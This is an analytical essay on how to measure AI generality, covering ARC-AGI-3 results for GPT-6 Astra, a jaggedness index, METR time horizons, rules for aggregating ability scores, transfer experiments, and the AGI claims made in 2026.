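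In the standard harness, Astra's score varied widely with the reasoning setting. It scored 62.7% at the highest setting, 38.6% at medium and 17.5% at low but, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning set to "none". With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. On the games it solved in both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens with the adapter. Much of its trouble in the standard harness therefore seems to come from having to reconstruct its earlier thinking.

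The adapter matches the conditions of the human study more closely than the standard harness does. People remember what they were trying to do from one move to the next, and they would find the game harder if they could keep only a page of notes between moves. The standard harness gives every company the same interface, but it handicaps a model more if its developers expected it to keep its reasoning between moves.

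Astra's notes in the standard harness give some idea of how it learns a game. It invented a shorthand for recording positions, rules and plans. One entry gives the turn number, the player's coordinates and the direction the player is facing, and notes that the player is carrying nothing. In a separate test, with a harness that let it write and run code, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For tu93 it began with a program for finding routes, and added one for combat when it met the guards and another for predicting where the patrols would go. It compared its predictions with what happened.

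### Did Astra learn as efficiently as people?

With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize describes this as beating the median tested person. The baseline is harder to beat than that, because it is the median among only the people who completed the level, and on many of the public games the median person never finished.

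Once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually needs about as many actions as a person, or fewer. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more, even after they learned to win.

The number of actions measures only one part of Chollet's definition, the experience a system needs in the new environment. The score doesn't adjust for priors. ARC-AGI-3 tries to equalise them by using unfamiliar games that require only core knowledge, but a model that has trained on thousands of invented games in the same format would have an advantage that the score doesn't show. ARC Prize can control the harness, but it can't inspect everything that OpenAI used to train Astra. The private games reduce this risk but don't remove it. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on the fully private games with 72.56%, using a system entered specifically for this test, so preparing for the format can evidently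 help a lot. The human players also had prior experience, and some had presumably spent years playing video games.

Action counts also leave out the cost of thinking, as does Chollet's formula. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Astra currently learns these games from less experience than people do but costs much more, though the price of a given level of performance tends to fall.

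### Why ARC Prize does not call this general intelligence

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can learn every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do. When it published the human study in April, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and presented the data as proof. In September it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call it AGI. This might look like moving the goalposts, especially since Chollet had said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI (reported in Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). Nvidia's chief executive was already claiming at the time that AGI had arrived.

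The two positions are consistent, however. If AGI means being able to learn anything people can, a system that fails at one kind of learning isn't AGI, but a system that succeeds at it may still fail at others. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Its other reasons concern the games themselves, which have a narrow format, rules that never vary by chance, and fixed goals that the player either reaches or doesn't. Work outside a test is seldom like that. The receptionist has to deal with guests who change their minds, and she gets no clear signal when she has handled a complaint well. The games are also short, as their designers aimed for a maximum of about 20 minutes, whereas she needed almost two weeks to learn the booking software and then had to remember it.

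In Chollet's terms, Astra's result is good evidence of broad generalisation, because Astra handled games whose mechanics its developers should not have been able to foresee. It is much weaker evidence of extreme generalisation, because all the games belong to one recognisable family.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Such a test will probably be harder to mark. A computer can check whether a player has won a game, but deciding whether an idea is new requires knowing what people had already thought of and what the model's training data contained.

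## How uneven are models compared with people?

GPT-6 Astra learned most of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people, but it does much worse than people at reading everyday scenes. In October 2026, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian released Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test with 522 questions about photographs and video clips. One question is whether a car will fit between two parked ones, and another is who in a room is quietly in charge. People answered 93.1% correctly. Astra scored highest of 25 models, at 53.6%, according to the Russian report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026).

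Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, count a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the human pattern, since people are also better at some things than at others. For example, most people find it easier to recognise a friend's face than to multiply 47 by 86 in their heads. A model with the same gap between the two tasks would be smooth, while one that multiplied perfectly but mixed up faces would be jagged.

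### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues turn this definition into a number in two steps:

z = (x − μ) / σ, cut off at −C and C

J = √(average of (z − z̄)²)

- x is the model's score on a task, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of human scores on the same task.
- z is therefore the number of standard deviations by which the model beats the human average or falls short of it.
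- C is a limit, set at 3 in their example, which stops one extreme result from swamping the others.
- z̄ is the model's average z-score.
- J is the *jaggedness index*, the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. It runs from 0 to C.

The human average is zero standard deviations from itself on every task, so people as a group get a J of 0 by construction. A model also gets 0 if it is two standard deviations better than the human average on every task, or two worse on every task.

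The paper's example uses two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is the original set of grid puzzles.

| Model and test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
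| Gemini 3 Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has an average z-score of 0.49, and both of its z-scores are 1.50 from that average, so its J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has a higher average, 1.38, and a lower J, 0.91. On these figures, the newer model is more capable and more even. Two tests are too few to describe a model, though, and Morris and colleagues chose them only to illustrate the method.

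A J of 0.91 is also hard to interpret without knowing how uneven individual people are. If people's scores on the two tests followed a normal distribution and correlated at 0.5, the median person's J would be about 0.34. Roughly 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile would be very unusual for a person.

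### How the choice of tasks moves the index

The two human baselines in the example come from different groups. Only students who do well in earlier contests can take the AIME, whereas the ARC-AGI-1 figure comes from a broader sample. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise J to 2.01 and 1.26.

The tests also cap a model's z-score, at 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model with perfect scores on both would therefore get a J of 0.47, not 0. These caps may explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's smoothness, since it had little room left to improve in mathematics and plenty on the puzzles.

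A third task can change the result more. The table recalculates J for several changes, one at a time.

| Change | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Limit of 1 instead of 3 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Extra task far above human ability | 1.71 | 1.06 |
| The same extra task with a limit of 5 | 2.46 | 1.86 |
| Extra task far below human ability | 2.05 | 2.19 |

The newer model is more jagged in the last row, and tasks like the one in that row do exist. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* describes BabyVision, a January 2026 test with 388 visual tasks, such as following a line through crossings or counting stacked blocks. Adults scored 94.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, which puts the model at the lower limit if the standard deviation of adults' scores is below about 15 points. Most of the other models did worse than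 the average three-year-old. If Gemini 2.5 Pro was also at the lower limit, adding this one test would change the trend from smoother to more jagged.

Without the limit, a task like multiplying ten-digit numbers, where a computer can be hundreds of standard deviations ahead of people, would dominate the index. But the limit can also hide real progress. If the adults' standard deviation on BabyVision were 4 points, a model could improve from 50% to 80% and stay at −3 throughout. Morris and colleagues suggest tying the limit to a human percentile, such as the 99th, or using medians, which extreme values affect less, though neither change solves the problem of choosing the tasks.

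### Easy questions, asked more than once

A model can be uneven within a single kind of task. It may count the mugs in a picture correctly and then miscount them on the next try. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. In one, the model sees a picture of several mugs of coffee and has to count the ones in front that have no steam. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

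Given four tries, the best five of the 18 models succeeded at least once on every family, so they could evidently do this kind of task. But they succeeded consistently, over repeated tries and close variants, on an average of 86% of the families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Other models did much worse. One succeeded at least once on more than 98% of the families but consistently on only 18.6%.

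This kind of reliability is part of breadth because, for practical purposes, a task is within a system's range only if someone can hand it to the system. Suppose a warehouse clerk wants a model to count the pallets in 20 photographs. If the model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has a 54% chance of getting all 20 right. The clerk doesn't know which photographs it got wrong, so has to recount them all. Failures on easy tasks also lower γ, the measure of generality based on difficulty curves, whereas failures on very hard ones don't.

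People make careless mistakes too. Adults get roughly 94% of the simple visual questions in BabyVision right. If their mistakes were random, a person with that score would get four in a row right only 78% of the time, so a consistency score of 86% isn't obviously below the human level. To find out, people would need to answer the same families of questions repeatedly under the same rules.

The exam's designers looked for failures, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it also makes the exam weak evidence of how often models fail easy tasks in general. They built every family from a seed question that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. Rojas reports that the designers are continuing in the same way, with a public contest for everyday questions that today's models still get wrong.

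Visual mistakes made up 73% of all wrong answers. Most of them came from misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) or miscounting objects (23%). Vision's share is large partly because 316 of the exam's 544 questions include an image, but the error rate on those questions must still be at least about twice as high as on the text questions. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Similarly, in Humanity's Sixth Sense, 94% of the errors were errors of perception and only 5% came from faulty logic, and longer reasoning sometimes made the answers worse.

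*HumanSightBench* (2026) suggests that the visual weakness is not a product of picking questions that models fail. Its designers argue that a test of human-level vision should establish that people can solve the questions, regardless of how models perform. They collected 2,876 questions on this principle, from reading text in images to tracking objects, and still found consistent weaknesses in models.

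Models are catching up with people faster on some visual tasks than on others. Epoch AI deliberately misassembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, photographed them, and asked models to find the mistakes using the official instructions. The best score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺*. The models could enlarge the photographs and run code, which may have helped. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* found in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the previous year's models had failed to solve. It still rated their geometric reasoning as similar to a young child's.

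### Measuring different kinds of work in human hours

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, but any work people do can be measured in time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, therefore proposed measuring a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR first times skilled people on each task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures against the logarithm of human time, and the time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

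METR compared horizons across domains in July 2025. On software, mathematics and science questions, the leading models' horizons ranged from about 50 minutes to more than three hours. On tasks where a model had to operate a computer by looking at its screen, they were 40 to 100 times shorter. Horizons on both kinds of task were growing at a similar rate, so computer use was a few years behind.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons have since grown to as much as 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's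 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within one profession, success depends heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. In October they succeeded on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied more by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 35% for launching it and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users. These tasks may also differ in length, which would explain some of the spread. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building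 research infrastructure.

OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's longest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as proof that charts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in messy real work. Some of the gap arises because the two scales time different people. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it times professionals who have never seen the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire, not for someone who knows the code. Someone who knows the code might finish the same task much faster, so 27 hours on METR's scale could be far fewer on OpenAI's. But Naam is right that a benchmark horizon can't be applied to office work without adjustment.

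The scale is also least certain for the longest tasks. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

### Why models are uneven

Feedback explains part of the unevenness. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, and it works best where a computer can check the result at once, such as whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Nobody can score the choice of a research direction that quickly. This fits the contrast in METR's results between coding and judgement, but not the contrast between text and images, since a computer can easily check how many mugs a model counted.

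Companies also choose what to train their models on. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR published descriptions of its tasks, and that most of those between 1.5 and 3.5 hours were security puzzles or machine learning projects. A company could buy or generate training material of those kinds, which would raise its model's horizon without a comparable gain elsewhere. The result would look the same whether the company was aiming at the benchmark or at customers who want that work done.

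In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) suggest that this unevenness comes from what training data leave out. They use the title phrase for brain functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from the text and images people produce. For instance, a published proof seldom records the bad ideas its writer tried or how she realised they were bad. Their list includes knowing one's own limits, switching strategy, lifelong learning, forming new explanations, common sense and emotional intelligence. At least one of these, lifelong learning, is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories.

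In the main example, three leading models of late 2025 were asked to build a web page for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but most often filled it with invalid positions, such as one where Black is already in check on White's turn. In an interactive session, one coding agent kept to its failing approach even after repeated feedback, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. A beginner might have struggled with the draggable pieces but would probably have tried out the endgames.

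Mineault and colleagues also sorted 37 benchmarks that three AI companies had used at model launches. Few tested the functions on their list, and the clearest exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and a simulation of customer support. Companies are unlikely to fix weaknesses that none of them measure, so the lack of tests could prolong the unevenness as well as hide it.

Their statistical evidence is less convincing. They divide the length of task a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes half the time (its 50% horizon). If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the ratio would be about 0.3. For models it has been about 0.2 since GPT-4, although the 50% horizon has grown from 4 minutes to 16 hours. They estimate 0.04 for people. They read a low ratio as an ability to recover from mistakes, which people have and models largely lack. However, a mixture of easy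 and hard tasks of the same length would also produce a low ratio. The human estimate also rests on only two points of a curve, one of which is a 50% horizon of 90 minutes. Taken literally, it means that skilled professionals fail a fifth of the tasks that should take them about four minutes.

The theory also does not easily explain models' weakness in vision, which is the best documented. Mineault and colleagues use a classification that puts visual perception among the abilities models have mastered, and the internet is full of pictures. The theory could be extended to cover vision, because captions mention what is interesting about a picture and omit obvious details, such as the number of mugs. Those details may therefore be as scarce in training data as private thought. This explanation is a guess, but it can be tested. The proposed remedy is to train models on records of how people think,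 such as eye movements, spoken thoughts and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of data. The ARC-AGI scores of 2026 suggest that models can gain some flexibility without this training.

An older explanation is evolution. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning was easier for computers than basic perception. Natural selection had far longer to improve sight than algebra, so people see without effort and find algebra hard. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that this is enough, because machines have steadily caught up on skills that evolution rewarded in people, including recognising faces, producing language and working out what others think. The evolutionary account explains why some tasks feel easy to people, but it doesn't predict well which of them a language model will fail.

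### Is jaggedness only a human point of view?

Morris and colleagues themselves call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept. If the baseline were a population of language models, people would be jagged. They could follow a line through a maze but would take several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and none could summarise a novel in a few seconds. If this objection is right, the index measures how much machines differ from people, not whether machines are uneven in themselves.

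The human baseline isn't arbitrary, because people have built jobs around abilities that people tend to have together. Coey illustrates the consequences with a simple model in which the value of a piece of work is the product of how well each part is done. Suppose a job has two parts. A person does both at 0.8, and an AI does one perfectly and the other at 0.3. The person's work is worth 0.64 and the AI's 0.3. If the employer can divide the job so that each does the part it is better at, the result is worth 0.8, and the AI's unevenness does little harm. If the parts can't be separated, the employer is better off with the person alone. Unevenness therefore matters less as employers learn to divide jobs differently.

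J does have the fault raised in the objection, because it treats a surplus of ability the same as a deficit. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had been as bad at mathematics as at the puzzles, its J would have dropped from 1.50 to 0, even though it would have been worse at one task and better at none. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can't do also needs its lowest z-score, which was −1.02 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

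## Can a system become more general while staying well short of human-level generalisation?

A model can improve at most abilities without improving at its weakest. Whether it has then become more general depends partly on how our definition of generality combines its scores. Only experiments can show whether a model that learns more tasks also improves at tasks it has not learned.

### More general by which rule?

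The AGI scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 are a convenient test case because both models have published scores for the same ten abilities. An *aggregation rule* combines a list of scores into one figure. The table applies eight rules, counting full marks for an ability as 100%.

| Rule | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 57% |
| Median | 25% | 50% |
| Abilities above zero | 6 | 9 |
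| Abilities with at least half marks | 2 | 5 |
| Abilities with full marks | 0 | 2 |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Minimum | 0% | 0% |
| At least half marks for every ability? | No | No |

The geometric mean is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so a single zero makes it zero.

By the first five rules, GPT-5 is more general than GPT-4 and still well short of full marks. By the other three, it is no more general than GPT-4, because both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The minimum still allows degrees of generality, since a model that scored 20% for memory storage and higher for everything else would have a minimum of 20%. Only the last rule makes generality all or nothing, because it sets a pass mark that every ability has to reach. Burnell and colleagues describe a profile of this kind, in which a system is above the human median in all ten faculties.

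The right rule for combining scores depends on how the system will be used. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that adding up scores lets a gain in one ability offset a failure in another. A law firm, for example, can't accept citations to sources that don't exist in exchange for better arithmetic. Hendrycks and colleagues use the mean, but they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would still be badly impaired. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

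The profiles also help to separate generality from generalisation. GPT-5's total score is more than twice GPT-4's, but it still scored zero for storing new memories and for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. These two parts of the test are among the closest to learning something new. If the scores are right, GPT-5 is much more general than GPT-4 but remains far below people in its ability to learn. The adaptation score is open to doubt, because models did well on a version of the card test used to measure it in the NeuroCognition experiments.

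### Penalising the weakest ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the mean and the minimum. He argues that abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory, so a severe weakness limits the whole system. His measure uses a family of averages:

G(p) = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

- s is the score for each ability, as a share of full marks.
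- p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary mean, and as p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily. As p falls further, the result approaches the minimum.

Fourati averages G(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He starts from a mean of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published total.) By this measure too, GPT-5 is more general than GPT-4, but its score is much further from the top of the scale than its mean is.

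Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula working, so his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16% instead of zero. Using one thousandth would double that figure, although both replacements represent the same complete failure.

The measure is also very sensitive to small gains in an ability that a system previously lacked. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from zero to 1%, its mean would rise by a tenth of a point, but Fourati's measure would jump from 24% to about 36%. Fourati also simulates a rise to 30% for an imaginary GPT-6, which would increase the mean by only three points but bring his measure to about 54%. A chart of the measure would therefore show a leap towards general intelligence when the model had gained only a limited ability to store memories.

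A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for memory would score about 38%, slightly less than a system with 40% for everything. The second system's abilities are more even, but many employers would still prefer the first, as long as a person could keep track of the information it can't remember.

Dividing the abilities more finely lowers the scores further. When Fourati applies a weighted geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score drops from 70% to 19% for on-the-spot reasoning and from 60% to about 1% for auditory processing. He concludes that even 24% is generous. But nearly everyone would score zero on something if abilities were divided finely enough, and the same calculation would give a person with excellent hearing and no musical judgement only 25% for auditory processing.

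Fourati cites the ARC-AGI-2 scores of two versions of GPT-5, 18% and 10%, as support because they are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since percentages from different tests have no common unit. GPT-5.6 later scored above 90% on the same puzzles, but that doesn't mean it had nine tenths of an adult's range of abilities.

### Is there a threshold?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that general intelligence arises in a jump, whereas all these rules assume that abilities can improve one at a time. He points out that some systems become universal through a small change. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits and a rule about their position are enough to write any whole number. Deutsch thinks people made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations. In his view, a mind that can do this can in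 principle understand anything that anyone can explain, and such minds differ only in things like speed, memory and interests. Adding skills to a machine that can't create explanations, he argues, brings it no closer to general intelligence.

On this account, a system's coverage could widen for decades without bringing it any closer to human generality. Once a machine became universal, it could understand any subject that people can. Its measured generality would still be a matter of degree, because with a poor memory and little time it would fail many tasks. In the same way, ten digits are enough to write any whole number, but a small page limits how long the number can be.

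In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a different reason for expecting abilities to arrive together. They think that general problem solving has a common core. Evolution prepared bees to build hives and beavers to build dams, but people can build both without having evolved to do either. Noticing an obstacle, finding a way round it and checking whether the plan still works are useful in engineering, politics and cookery. A machine that acquired these skills in one field would therefore have them in others, including fields it had not been trained in. Their view implies that machines will improve at many kinds of task together, and fairly suddenly.

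Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* explains why Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks machines became general when they mastered language. Agüera y Arcas argues that predicting the next word in a text requires a good deal of knowledge about the world and produces a system that people can ask to do almost anything. On this view, the earliest large language models were general, though barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in people, who can lose it through brain damage and still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division.

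Gradualists think nothing special happens at any point on the scale. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats both the number of tasks a system can do and how well it does them as continuous, which makes any line between general and narrow systems arbitrary. He still thinks the human level is a natural place to draw one, because a machine with a narrower range remains a tool, while one that can do nearly everything people do could replace workers outright. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel likewise criticised the Levels of AGI scheme for sorting systems into only two classes of breadth. Gradualists expect abilities to improve at different times, and each improvement to help most with similar tasks.

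Progress so far looks gradual and uneven. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, and METR's time horizons were far shorter for operating a computer than for writing software. Deutsch, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that no machine has crossed the threshold yet, so this unevenness doesn't count against their theories. That answer is consistent, but it means present systems can hardly test those theories. Agüera y Arcas can't give the same answer because he thinks the threshold has already been crossed. If language opened the way to everything else, it is odd that models can write fluently about a photograph but still miscount the objects in it.

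### Wider coverage or better transfer?

A system can do a new task because somebody trained it for that task, or because it carried over skills from other tasks. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), Richard Ngo called these the task-based and generalisation-based approaches. He compared the first to electricity, a general technology that people still have to adapt to each use. In the second, a system does new tasks with little or no specific training, much as people do modern jobs for which evolution never prepared them. Ngo expected task-based training to go a long way where data are plentiful, but thought it a poor way to produce, for example, a machine that could run a large company, since the machine could not practise on a huge number of real companies.

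Two systems of these kinds could have identical scores for all ten abilities and differ completely on an eleventh task. More tests don't necessarily tell them apart. Reynolds uses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but also the hypothesis that they are green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, good results in law, mathematics, programming and spatial reasoning fit both the hypothesis that a model is generally capable and the hypothesis that it can handle short tasks in familiar formats without tools. Good results in a fifth subject tested in the same way would also fit both hypotheses, but a longer task or an unfamiliar format might distinguish them.

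People can easily mistake evidence about one step for evidence about the next. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools retrieved real documents before answering. Reynolds notes that researchers who tested such tools found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

The clearest way to study transfer is to control what a system learns and then test it on something else. In DeepMind's 2021 XLand experiment, agents played in a simulated three-dimensional world with software-generated landscapes and goals, such as getting a yellow ball next to a purple pyramid. By the end of training, they had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. They could then score in nearly every playable new game from the same generator, and they made some progress in games like hide-and-seek that their designers had kept out of training. The agents transferred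 what they had learned, but only to games with the same physics, objects and controls.

In 2025 three groups ran controlled experiments with language models. Tianzhe Chu and colleagues taught models a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, improved under the changed rule, while models trained to imitate worked solutions got worse.

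Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had gained little in other subjects. They then trained copies of a single model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning improved in other subjects, while those trained by imitation often lost abilities the model already had. So the same training material can broaden or narrow a model, depending on the training method.

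Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used 92,000 problems from six fields to train language models with reinforcement learning. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from other fields, but improving at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables required problems of the same kind. Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, programming and science are common in the text from which language models first learn. Reinforcement learning may therefore have drawn out skills the models already had, in which case the apparent transfer depended on what that text covered.

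All three experiments support the gradualists, because transfer came in degrees and varied with subject and method. They also fit the results from the small models described in the first section, which learned a rule when their training was varied enough and otherwise memorised. None of the three experiments involved the largest commercial models, which may transfer more.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggests that learning ability can also improve without an increase in overall breadth. It did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, both models scored 61 on an index of general reasoning by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Astra also fell in the ranking for workplace tasks from 44 occupations and did worse on customer support, scientific programming and long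 documents. Losses can cancel out gains in an average, so the equal index scores don't prove that nothing else improved, but they show that a large gain on one test of learning isn't enough to infer improvement everywhere.

### The argument that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego, who argue that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth within them. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, since people misremember and no one knows everything, and it doesn't require a human way of thinking. It also doesn't require much physical ability,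 since Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Chen and colleagues grade the evidence for general intelligence in three tiers. A system at the lowest tier can hold an adequate conversation. A system at the second, expert tier wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and is competent at creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues judge that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do the models.

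They are right that many critics ask more of machines than of people. However, success at their expert tier is much better evidence of a person's other abilities than of a machine's. Prunty and colleagues observe that employers select applicants by specialist skills because they can assume that every adult shares the basic ones. A teenager with an olympiad medal can almost certainly also remember yesterday's conversation and see which of two cups is in front, but a model with the same medal may be unable to do either.

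Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on tests differs from general intelligence. They note that pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among new photographs, but this didn't make them flexible thinkers. They also cite a comparison in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when evidence was thin, people withheld judgement while models tended to give confident verdicts.

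The news example is relevant because it identifies a case in which models behave differently, in a way that could matter in other tasks. Other parts of the reply are weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that recent writers changed the meaning of AGI by defining it in economic terms, but Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition was already about taking over people's work. They also argue that the process behind an answer matters, yet they appeal to the definition of Legg and Hutter, who ignore how a machine works as long as it succeeds.

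They describe AI's results on open mathematical problems as mostly rapid recombination of known techniques on isolated and sometimes obscure questions, but this may already be out of date. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company says an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it.

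### The announcements of September 2026

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March that AGI was here. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed a test to him, which was whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang thought it could, and added that Fridman had not required the company to keep its value. A machine could pass this test without being very general, because building a successful company requires only some human abilities.

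OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Huang posted that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts this as his third such declaration. Huang's post did not mention a billion-dollar company.

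Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had co-signed the reply to Chen and colleagues, objected that Huang had given no evidence or definition. He also asked whether Huang had a financial motive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Such a motive is a reason to check the claim but not evidence that it is false. Marcus was more positive about Astra. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him as calling it apparently a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because, during some of its most impressive work, Astra builds explicit symbolic models of the world, an approach he had long recommended.

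Marcus wrote his own test with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Its ten tasks include writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours. Success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the tasks require something closer to superintelligence. That objection is fair for the screenplay, which almost no educated adult could write, but not for laughing at the right moments in a film.

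AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assesses Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The society found no definition or threshold in either Huang's or Brockman's statement, and no generally accepted test of AGI. Astra's published results range from 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems to 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows across several applications. For some of the tests, including Turing's imitation game, the society could cite evidence only from earlier GPT models. A company's models may together cover more than any one of them does, and the society warns against crediting Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model generated.

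### Facts and standards

Most of these people could accept the same list of scores and still disagree, because they require different things of a general system.

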